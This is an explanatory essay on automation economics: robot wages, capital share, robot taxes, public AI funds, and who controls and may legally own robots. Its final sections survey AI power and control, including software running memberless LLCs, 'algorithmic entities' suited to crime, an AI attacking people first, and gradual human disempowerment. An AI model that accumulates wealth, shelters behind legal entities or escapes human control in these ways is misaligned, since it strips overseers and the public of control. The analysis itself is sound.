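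The person's wage depends on what the robot's time is worth. If robots are so scarce that an hour of robot time is worth $100, a packed box is worth $2 and the person earns $40 an hour. If robots become common and an hour costs $5, a box is worth 10 cents and the person earns $2 an hour. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases. It guarantees that somebody would gain by hiring the person at some wage, but not that the person could live on that wage. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but their work was not necessarily worth the cost of their feed.

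A more sophisticated version of the argument relies on opportunity cost, because a machine used for one task can't be used for another at the same time. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the common comparison of people living alongside advanced AI to ants living alongside people. Even a superintelligence would have better uses for its time than some of the jobs ants could do, so it might still gain by trading with them. Benzell and Fradkin suggest that Restrepo's model expresses this idea mathematically. The model supports the claim that human work keeps some value, but limits that value to the computing power the work saves.

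Restrepo also points out that a machine economy that kept growing would have to do at least part of every essential task itself, because people's fixed output would otherwise hold back everything else. It would be in the position of a very large country trading with a small one, where the large country may produce both goods itself and its costs then set the price. The principle is commonly misread as implying that machines would specialise in some tasks and leave the rest to people.

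### Customers who prefer people

The other common reply is that people will want some services from other people. This argument is stronger because it could remove the wage ceiling. If a customer wants a human priest, a robot's task effectiveness as a priest is zero, and the customer won't hire it however low its price. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even if machines could technically do everything. Binder likewise expects human services such as babysitting to become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

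Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive a big enough difference in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human. He seems right about services where the customer mainly wants a result, such as recovering from an illness. People already take millions of driverless taxi rides, so many passengers evidently don't insist on a human driver. His argument is less convincing where customers are paying partly for the person, as in a football match or a wedding.

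Whether such jobs could support most workers depends on how much of their income people spend on these services. About two-thirds of American GDP now goes to labour. Suppose output grew tenfold, machines did everything else, and people spent 10 per cent of their income on services from other people. Total wages would be about 50 per cent higher than today. If people spent only 5 per cent, total wages would be a quarter lower than today.

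The money might also go to very few people. A popular singer can perform to a stadium, but most people who would like to sing for a living can't attract a large enough audience. Korinek and Suh find that when workers differ in skill, automation can keep raising the pay of a shrinking group of stars while most other workers' labour loses its value. Childcare is more promising because one person can look after only a few children at a time. But childminders could not live by selling their services only to each other. To buy food and houses made by machines, they would need customers with income from capital.

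## Who owns the robots and receives their income

Most people own too little capital to live on the income from it. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own. The poorer half of American households own 1 per cent of the public shares held by households. If robots pushed wages down, these people would need some of the robots' income to pay a childminder or anyone else.

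It might reach them without their owning a robot, because the value of a robot's work doesn't all go to its owner.

### Dividing up the work of one robot

A rented Digit that works 120 hours a week at full human speed does work that would cost $200,000 a year in human labour. The table divides that sum using Agility's projected launch costs and Sankar's assumed loan, with one-off costs spread over five years.

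| Who receives it | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| The customer, as a saving on labour | $93,000 |
| Makers of the parts | $30,000 |
| Installers and repair technicians | $18,000 |
| The lender, as interest | $4,700 |
| Agility, before overheads and research | $54,300 |

Agility's share has to cover the software that controls the robot. A robot maker that licensed this software from a supplier would pay the supplier part of its share, much as taxi companies that buy Pony's cars pay Pony licence fees. If the warehouse stands on rented land, the landlord may capture some of the customer's $93,000 when the lease is renewed.

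At half human speed the work is worth only $100,000. The customer then loses $7,000 a year, while everyone else in the table receives as much as before.

Competition would also change the division. A rival that could build an equally good robot for the same money could charge about $58,500 a year and still earn 10 per cent on its outlay, before overheads and research. If Agility had to match that price, $48,500 a year would move from Agility to its customer. Warehouses also compete with each other, so they would eventually have to pass most of the saving on to shoppers.

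### The ordinary return, and what stays scarce

As with taxis, investors keep adding robots until falling rental prices leave only an ordinary return. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht explains that a machine has to earn enough to cover its loss of value plus the return that savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year. Suppose a $100,000 robot loses 30 per cent of its value in a year, mostly because better models come out. If savers demand 3 per cent, the robot must earn $33,000 that year after running costs, of which $30,000 replaces the lost value and $3,000 makes the owner richer.

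Competition can't remove a gain that comes from owning something nobody can make more of. Economists call this gain a scarcity rent. A city might, for example, allow only 1,000 robotaxis and issue a permit for each. The newer Waymo car in the earlier table has about $37 a day, or $13,500 a year, left after all its costs, including a 10 per cent cost of capital. Without the limit, companies would add cars until fares fell and this surplus disappeared. Because the limit preserves the surplus, an investor who wants a 10 per cent return would pay up to $135,000 for a permanent permit, more than the car costs. The gain goes to whoever received the first permits free, and a company that later buys one at that price earns an ordinary 10 per cent.

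How long a rent lasts depends on how soon somebody can add to the supply. Chipmakers can build more factories, though it takes years. Patents expire, and producers can find substitutes for some minerals, but a particular piece of land stays scarce permanently.

Robot makers may therefore not gain the most. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, while Nvidia and the big cloud companies make large profits from the infrastructure that AI runs on. Trammell and Patel say the developers of a new technology have usually received less of the profit than the owners of the things used with it. Most of the growth that railways made possible, for example, went to people who traded the goods that trains carried.

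Trammell and Patel don't expect landowners to receive most of the world's income soon. Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of it, and that share shows few signs of rising. They think the share would approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the planet.

### How wages limit inequality

Suppose one household owns $100,000 in assets and another owns $10,000. Each earns a 5 per cent return on its assets and $50,000 in wages. Their incomes are $55,000 and $50,500, so the first household's income is about 9 per cent higher. Without wages, their incomes would be $5,000 and $500, and the first household's would be ten times the second's.

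Wages also let the poorer household catch up. If each household leaves its returns invested and adds $5,000 of its wages every year, then after 20 years one has about $431,000 and the other $192,000. The gap in wealth has narrowed from tenfold to just over twofold. Without wages, it stays tenfold as long as both households save the same share of their income and earn the same return. If the richer household earned 7 per cent and the poorer one 5, and both reinvested everything, the gap would be 26-fold after 50 years. (A household living on $500 a year can't reinvest much, so the real gap would be wider.)

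### Trammell and Patel's inequality spiral

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Shulman, apply this to a whole economy. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines needed people to operate them. A carpenter with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As the rich accumulated capital, each extra machine earned less and wages rose, so the process corrected itself. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries.

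Robots that need no operators would end this correction. Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can supply a good substitute for everything people make, capital's share of income will approach 100 per cent, and income will be at least as unequal as the ownership of capital. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

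The figure for shares may be the best guide to who would receive the robots' income, since much of what poorer households own is housing. Robots wouldn't make housing more productive, and a cheap house isn't used to make robots or chips. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so little of that price is for land that a robot factory might want.

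Inequality would then keep growing if the rich continued to save more and to earn higher returns. They earn higher returns partly because they can invest in private companies, which small investors can't easily do. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machinery for workers who lack it.

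### Would capital's share really reach 100 per cent?

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent, but thinks it would take extreme assumptions to reach 100. One such assumption is that machines become perfect substitutes for people. Wages would then fall only to the wage ceiling, so labour would not become worthless, as he says it would. Labour's share approaches zero only if robots also become very cheap or very numerous.

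Capital could instead grow without limit, but only if a new machine always earns more than the return savers demand plus its loss in value, however many machines already exist. Albrecht thinks rapid progress makes this harder, because a robot that goes out of date within a few years has to earn back its cost quickly.

Binder's calculations suggest that an automated economy could easily exceed this threshold at first. An economy that doubles every year grows by 100 per cent a year after replacing worn-out equipment, about three times Albrecht's example of 33 per cent. The return would fall if land or another input ran short, or if customers valued extra output less and less. So Albrecht is probably right that the return can't stay high forever, but it could stay high long enough to greatly change who owns what. Even a capital share of 80 per cent would be twice the top of the historical range.

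Other critics question whether today's legal rights would survive the change. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economists in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some of those assumptions are false. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay commented that AI systems might end up owning the capital themselves.

### Owning the robot that replaces you

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman had argued ten years earlier that the remedy is for workers to own a substantial part of the machines. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Freeman (2015) imagines a robot that can do your job and earn your current pay. If you own it, you keep your income and no longer have to work. If somebody else owns it, you have to look for another job, probably at lower pay. The robot and its output are identical in both cases, so the difference comes from who owns it.

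He prefers employee ownership, through share trusts, stock options, profit-sharing or discounted shares. He cites the British retailer John Lewis and the Spanish cooperative group Mondragon, and says companies that give workers a stake perform better on average because people work harder and smarter.

One robot would not preserve a worker's pay for long. Suppose a woman earning $50,000 a year buys a $50,000 robot that lasts five years and costs $10,000 a year to run. If it earns her old wage, she keeps $30,000 a year after running costs and depreciation. Once other people buy the same robot, competition pushes its earnings down to about $22,500, and she keeps $2,500, or 5 per cent of the robot's price. At that return, she would need 20 robots, costing $1 million, to replace her wage.

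Employee ownership does nothing for people without an employer, and a company that has replaced most of its staff has few employees to share with. Workers who own part of their company also risk losing their savings along with their jobs if it fails. In *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, Freeman (2018) therefore recommends wider ownership through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds.

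### Could cheaper goods make up for it?

A smaller share of income can still buy more if robots make goods cheap enough. For example, a household might earn $50,000 and spend $17,000 on housing and $33,000 on everything else. If its income halves to $25,000 but robots cut the price of everything except housing by 80 per cent, it can buy all it bought before for $23,600 and have $1,400 left. If its rent also doubles, the same purchases cost $40,600, which is $15,600 more than its income.

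The outcome depends on how much people spend on things that stay scarce, and on whether they have any income at all. The household with $10,000 in savings and no wage would receive $500 a year instead of $50,500. Prices would have to fall by 99 per cent for it to buy what it used to.

Most people could become better off while inequality grew enormously, and Trammell and Patel say that wages might be very high in absolute terms. Cheaper goods alone would help a household with a small income much more than one with no income.

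### Who would buy what the robots make

If robots replace workers who earned $4 million a year and prices don't change, that $4 million goes to the robots' owners, suppliers and lenders. As long as they spend or invest it, total spending stays the same. This partly answers the common objection that robots can't put everyone out of work profitably, because nobody would be left to buy the products.

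Robot owners would buy different things from the families, however. An owner with an extra $4 million won't buy as much food as 80 families, so a robot that packs groceries might stand idle while shipyards and robot factories had more orders than they could fill. Mass unemployment could therefore ruin the return on robots that serve ordinary customers, but not on robots in general.

The objection is also stronger in the short run. People who lose their jobs cut their spending at once, while owners may hold on to their cash if they see sales falling. Freeman gives economists' usual answer, that government spending and lower interest rates can restore demand. He notes that earlier fears that machines would cause lasting unemployment proved false when economies recovered. This record is weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly every job, because more spending would not then create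 more jobs.

A company can't prevent the problem by keeping its own workers, because it would pay their full wages and they would spend most of the money elsewhere. Payments to everyone, funded by a tax on owners, could allow people to keep buying goods. Owners usually wouldn't gain, because even if the money came back to them as sales, they would have to supply goods in return. They could gain if their robots would otherwise stand idle.

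### How the remedies work

Governments could take part of the robots' income in several ways, which have different effects on the next robot purchase. The table uses the example of a $100,000 robot that lasts five years and earns $10,000 a year after running costs and depreciation.

| Policy | Public income a year from each robot | Investor's return on another robot |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $0 | 10 per cent |
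| 5 per cent tax on buying robots | $1,000 | 8.6 per cent |
| 20 per cent tax on capital income | $2,000 | 8 per cent |
| 2 per cent yearly tax on wealth | $2,000 at first | about 8 per cent |
| 20 per cent tax on what owners spend | $2,000 if they spend all the income, $0 if they reinvest it | 10 per cent |
| Public fund takes half the shares once | $5,000 | 10 per cent if nobody expects it to happen again |

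### Taxes on robots

A tax on robots raises the wage ceiling. If it adds 10 per cent to the cost of a Digit that works at half human speed, the ceiling rises from $34 an hour to $37.40, so a warehouse that pays $36 an hour would keep its workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots that are barely cheaper than people do the most harm to wages, and a small tax would deter firms from buying those robots. But the government collects no robot tax from a warehouse that keeps its workers, so the tax can't both protect a job and raise money from its replacement.

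Two economic studies support only limited taxes on robots. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that a government should tax robots while workers who can no longer change occupation are still in the labour force, and stop once they have retired. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) estimates that the best tax for the United States is between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, and shows that this rate may fall as automation advances. Both studies concern an economy in which most people still live on wages.

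Bill Gates has called for a robot tax since 2017. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports that he renewed the call in August 2026, arguing that the tax system encourages employers to use machines. American companies pay payroll tax on wages and can deduct the whole cost of a new machine in the first year, a rule that Congress made permanent in 2025. For a $200,000 robot, with a 21 per cent corporate tax rate and a 10 per cent cost of capital, the immediate deduction is worth about $6,300 more than one spread over five years, or about 3 per cent of the price. Abolishing the immediate deduction would therefore have a similar effect to the tax that Costinot and Werning recommend.

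It would also avoid having to define a robot. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking, "What counts as one robot?" A warehouse could use one Digit or several Autopickers, and a tax per machine would favour the Digit regardless of which option did more work. The International Federation of Robotics opposes taxing machines and prefers taxes on profits, according to Infobae's *Bill Gates tiene la fórmula para evitar que los robots reemplacen* (2026).

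Driverless cars are easier to define. A British think tank, the Centre for British Progress, has proposed a levy of about 88 pence a mile to cover the congestion they cause. Realtid's *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor?* reports that this could raise £47 billion a year by 2050, and that the self-driving company Wayve objects to it. Goldman Sachs expects driverless rides to cost $1 a mile or less in the long run, which is less than the levy. The think tank wants the levy introduced before there are enough users of driverless cars to oppose it.

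Other proposals are no further along. According to CNews' *Российский профсоюз просит ввести «налог на роботов» для поддержки людей* (2026), a Russian union asked its government in March 2026 to subsidise industrial robots first, then charge companies for the jobs the robots replace from 2030 to 2035. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed excise taxes on automation and an end to full deductions for equipment, according to the Tax Foundation. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes a separate bill that would tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, to pay for jobs in building and care if AI causes mass unemployment.

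The Cato Institute (2026) disputes the case for all such taxes, arguing that AI has not caused labour's share of income to fall and that capital is not undertaxed. The first claim has some support, since Freeman reports that labour's share fell in 26 of 30 developed countries between 1990 and 2009, well before current AI. But the case for a tax designed for a future fall doesn't depend on AI having caused the earlier one.

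### Taxes on capital and on spending

Trammell and Patel favour a worldwide capital tax that rises with wealth. They accept that it would slow growth, because people would save less and robots would multiply more slowly, but they see almost no other way to limit inequality.

Albrecht replies that the tax would lower workers' wages. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax means they will fund only machines that earn 10 per cent before tax. Companies then build fewer machines, so workers have less equipment and earn less. International agreement would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but not from spending it instead of investing. This is a good objection while most people work with machines for a living. It weakens as wages shrink, because people who earn no wage wouldn't be hurt by lower wages and would still receive the payments that the tax funds.

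Higher returns would also make it easier to move capital abroad. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5 per cent return, it takes about a decade for the investor to have twice as much capital in the other country as in the one that raised taxes. At 100 per cent, it takes a year at most.

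A tax on spending avoids some of this because it doesn't penalise saving. In an added note, Trammell and Patel say that a flat spending tax, with the proceeds shared equally, would be efficient in a simple model of an automated economy. But it wouldn't stop wealth from becoming more concentrated, because owners who reinvested everything would pay nothing until they spent the money.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, similarly distinguish final services from productive capital. Taxing a robotaxi ride, a final service, makes rides more expensive. Taxing a robotic arm in a robot factory raises the price of every robot it later helps make, and of anything those robots build. They compare a tax on computing power to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", as quoted in Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*.

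Scarcity rents are easier to tax without reducing production. The city with 1,000 robotaxi permits could auction them for up to $135,000 each without reducing the number of taxis, and landowners can't move their land abroad to avoid a tax. But a tax can't take more than the rent, so as long as natural resources earn 5 per cent of income, taxing them can't raise more than 5 per cent of income.

### Public funds and broad share ownership

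Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales would pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares. Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check* adds that the bill covers advanced robotics companies. The LPE Project describes this kind of scheme as one in which a company issues new shares to a public trust. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million. It would need no cash and could keep all its factories, but its existing shareholders' stake would be halved.

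Sanders values the fund at nearly $7 trillion and plans to pay out 5 per cent a year, which is about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Replacing a $50,000 wage would take about 50 times as much. The payments might also be hard to fund at first, because companies that make no profit can't pay dividends and the fund would have to sell shares. New companies would owe the tax once they reached $200 million in sales, and the prospect of losing half of a successful business might discourage some founders.

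*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey that found 69 per cent support for such a transfer. OpenAI had made its own proposal for a public wealth fund in April. But the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. The precedents are the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. Norway's is worth $2.3 trillion and Alaska's pays residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*.

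The Trump administration has been acquiring stakes in companies but has not created a fund that pays citizens. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts deals with 41 companies by November 2026, of which 15 had closed, four had partly closed and 22 had only been announced. The Senate's defence bill, still before Congress, would let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries until 2037. Holtz-Eakin asks who would win a contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. A public robot fund would have the same conflict of interest whenever a safety rule threatened its dividend.

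Some workers already own part of the AI industry through their pensions. American state and local pension funds hold between $578 billion and $707 billion of AI-related shares, or 9 to 11 per cent of their assets, according to UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*. These shares are risky. Nvidia's share price fell by 47.5 per cent between 6 October and 20 November 2026, during which time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, suddenly resigned. The price recovered part of the loss after the board reinstated him.

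A fund that owned shares in every industry would reduce this risk, but people who own shares directly can also sell them. If a family with no wages sold its shares to pay for an emergency, it would have no income to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. A public fund that pays out only dividends already limits this, although a government short of money could still spend the fund's capital.

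## Who controls robots that pay their own way

A public fund could own half the shares in a robot company and still be unable to stop one of its robots. Legal ownership determines who receives a machine's income and who can sell the machine. Technical control is the ability to change a machine's software or shut it down. Users have practical control if they can cope without the machine well enough to stop it. One company might hold all three, or they might be split among three parties.

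### A rented fleet

Suppose a warehouse rents 100 Digit robots, and each one works at human speed for 120 hours a week. The maker owns the robots and keeps the software keys, which are secret codes it uses to sign updates. The robots install only updates with a valid signature, so the warehouse's managers can't change how the robots behave beyond the settings the maker leaves open, and they can't hire a rival company to do it.

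They can still stop the robots. Anyone on the warehouse floor can press a stop button, and turning off the chargers would halt a fleet of Digit 5s in about 90 minutes. But the fleet does the work of 300 full-time employees. If the warehouse has let those people go and needs eight weeks to replace them, about $3.1 million worth of work goes undone. After that, the new staff cost $9.3 million a year more than the robots did.

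| Action | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Stop a robot immediately | The warehouse or the maker |
| Change how the robots behave | The maker |
| Sell the robots | The maker |
| Take the robots away | The maker, or its lender if it defaults on a loan secured on them |
| Order the whole fleet to stop | A court or regulator |
| Keep the business running without robots | The warehouse, if it can find 300 workers |

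If the maker went bankrupt, the robots might keep working for a while, but nobody could fix a fault in their software without the keys. The customer could pay an independent agent to hold copies of the code and keys and release them if the maker failed. Each extra copy adds risk, because a thief with the keys would have as much control over every robot as the maker has.

Control of robotaxis can be divided in a similar way. A partner that buys cars from Pony owns them, but it would have little use for them without Pony's technology. A taxi that owned itself would be no more independent if its manufacturer still controlled the technology it ran on.

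### Rules on software and foreign makers

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, deals mainly with technical control. Makers must fit most machines with an emergency stop and protect the control system against foreseeable tampering. If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, someone must be able to correct it at any time. The regulation excludes ordinary road vehicles, so robotaxis come under other rules.

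The regulation also gives customers a reason to leave the manufacturer in control of the robots' software. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine can take on its manufacturer's legal duties, so a warehouse that replaced the software might have to prove that the robots were still safe. The regulation requires a way to stop a dangerous machine, but that doesn't help a business that can't afford to stop it.

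Governments also worry about foreign makers, because another government could order them to disable their robots or to collect information through the robots' cameras. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against selling connected cars whose automated driving software has links to China or Russia, starting with 2027 models. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with 2030 models. The rule doesn't cover warehouse robots. Such rules change which government can give the maker orders, but a customer who rents from a domestic maker still doesn't control the robots' software.

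### Whether a machine can own property

In American law, a machine cannot own property, because only a legal person can hold rights and duties. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. The law of agency, which governs one party acting for another, also requires both parties to be persons, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. If a delivery robot orders a tyre, the law therefore treats the robot as its owner's tool, and the owner has to pay.

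In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern observed that Bitcoin lets software control wealth "in its own right", because no bank has to open an account for it. But software that merely controls money can't sue someone who takes it. Bayern proposed putting software in charge of a company, which can sue.

His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

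1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the machine that runs the software, and any rights in the software, to the company.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

The software still has no rights of its own, but it decides how the company uses its rights. It could have the company buy a taxi, sign a repair contract or sue a customer. The software needn't be very intelligent, but the company would need a lawyer on call, because it can lose a lawsuit by default if it doesn't respond.

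Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules allow for an LLC that temporarily has no members. This answers the argument from definitions well, but Bayern needs much more than a temporary gap, and New York sets a default time limit for appointing a new member. Virginia's statute has no such default limit, so it is a better example for him.

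Bayern also describes methods that don't depend on a company without members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to agree to any change. If 20 of them promised to vote against every change, a proposal could get at most 980 votes. A court can dissolve a deadlocked company, but Bayern says courts rarely do. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of powerless members.

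He needs only one state to accept one of these methods, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. His case looks strong on this point, since lawmakers would struggle to outlaw every arrangement that leaves members powerless without affecting ordinary businesses. But the company would still depend on whoever held the software keys and have to earn enough to pay its bills.

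### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's method works and finds it alarming. LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity with no human controller. It would have a company's rights, including the rights to privacy, to a lawyer and to spend money on political campaigns. It could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

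LoPucki identifies four weaknesses in company law that make this hard to prevent:

- Algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries.
- Companies can quickly move to a different legal system.
- Governments, especially in the United States, often can't tell who controls the companies they register.
- States compete to register companies, so a state that tightened its rules would lose business to the others.

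LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime because they have no body to imprison and no fear of death, and because they could trade through a company without revealing that they are algorithms.

Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) points out that ordinary corporations already show much of the behaviour LoPucki fears. But their directors can go to prison, which gives them a personal reason to obey the law.

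Luna's poor sales at Andon Market are evidence against LoPucki's further suggestion that AI researchers might already have solved the problem of earning an income. A lawful gift shop is a poor test of how much software could earn from crime, but an entity that can't cover its costs survives only as long as somebody keeps giving it money.

Banning companies without members would do little to stop a criminal algorithm because, as Bayern notes, its promoter could put a false name on the paperwork. A requirement to verify who really controls each company would address LoPucki's concern more directly and would also help catch human criminals.

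### State laws against AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood, to declare that AI isn't conscious, or both, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Four of the bills have become law. The table shows the position in late 2026 in those four states and in others with notable activity.

| State | Status |
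|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026; not among the enacted laws by September |
| Ohio | In committee, with a mid-December deadline |
| Missouri and Wisconsin | Bills introduced for 2026; not among the enacted laws by September |
| Kentucky | A legislator has requested a bill for 2027 |

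The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports the Oklahoma vote. Ohio's bill looks unlikely to pass this year. The committee's chairman, Thad Claggett, is a leading supporter of denying AI personhood, but News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that he considers none of the committee's eight AI bills ready for a vote.

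Supporters of these bills have several motives. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that have appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run AI systems for public office. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to prevent criminals from blaming an AI system for what they did with it, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of the bills, also lists religious belief and child safety. The earliest bills were mostly a reaction to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and other natural things.

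Utah's law reflects that history. *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, weather, plants and astronomical objects. The accompanying definition of legal personhood (Utah Legislature, 2024) covers the rights of companies as well as individuals, so Utah's courts can't give an AI system even the limited status of a company. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged the law in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), arguing that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

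These laws may not affect Bayern's method. AI Frontiers notes that they don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a company. In Bayern's arrangement the company is the legal person, so nobody has to recognise the software as one. Two of the four states, Utah and Tennessee, even provide for something similar. According to *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, they and Wyoming have created forms of company that smart contracts can manage.

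Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further and would prevent AI from owning property or holding corporate office. They might still not cover a company whose operating agreement requires it to follow the software's decisions without giving the software any office.

AI Frontiers argues that the main effect of laws denying AI personhood is to stop judges from recognising it on their own initiative. A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, though it might not do so for years, so The Regulatory Review overstates the effect when it objects that these laws close the question permanently.

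### The case for giving AI some rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their argument concerns AI that has its own goals and is powerful enough to threaten people. People and such an AI each have a reason to disable the other first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if the two can trade, and trade adds 4 for each, peace is worth 7 and neither gains by attacking first. Trade requires enforceable rights, because an AI that can't own money has no reason to work for a promise of payment.

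The rights don't remove all the danger. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (it gets 1 rather than nothing), so peace also depends on each side believing that the other wants it. And in this example, trade has to add more than 2 to the value of peace. If machines could eventually do nearly everything for themselves, people might have too little to sell. Comparative advantage would guarantee some gain from trade, but that gain might be too small.

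AI Frontiers also supports rights because a court could punish an AI that owned something, perhaps by fining it or cutting off its access to computing power. This would work only if the AI needed resources to achieve its goals. The AI wouldn't have to be conscious, since courts fine companies, which aren't conscious either.

The main objection to giving machines property rights is that it would help them accumulate wealth and power. A machine that started with $100,000 and reinvested everything at 10 per cent would have about $11.7 million after 50 years, while a household that spent the same returns would still have $100,000. AI Frontiers replies that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without legal status. But weaker systems might find it harder to keep money that no court would protect.

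It is also unclear whom a court would punish. An AI system can make a thousand copies of itself, and fining one copy may not matter to the others. Arbel et al. (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. If one of the AIs causes harm, the victim can trace the harm to a company with known owners. The company also holds the computing power that its AIs need, so they have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Over time, each company would behave like a single agent that tries to avoid losing its assets.

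That last step is an untested prediction about how AIs would respond to incentives. Andon Market already has part of the structure, but Luna has done more to please its staff than to protect its budget.

### How people could lose control gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI rebelling or secretly planning to take over. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, vote and fight. If machines took over those roles one at a time, these institutions would have less reason to serve people. Applied to robots, the argument has five premises: robots spread because they are profitable, users come to depend on them, stopping them becomes costly, people delegate decisions to them, and human influence shrinks.

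Specialised warehouse machines already seem profitable, but humanoids have yet to show a dependable return, so the evidence for the spread of robots is mixed. Governments could also restrict robots, though Binder doubts that a complete ban would last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state refused the robots, the factories would go to a neighbouring state. If the United States and China both refused them, they would still have to stop every other country from developing or importing them. This is a strong argument against relying on a ban, but a weaker one against safety conditions, because a maker that wants European customers has to meet European rules wherever its factory is.

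Owners have good reason not to depend too much on one supplier. The warehouse with 100 Digits could keep 30 workers in reserve to do the most urgent jobs if the fleet stopped. This would cost about $2 million a year, about a fifth of what the warehouse saves by renting robots. A competitor with no reserve workers could charge less in every year without a stoppage, so price competition might force the warehouse to give up its own.

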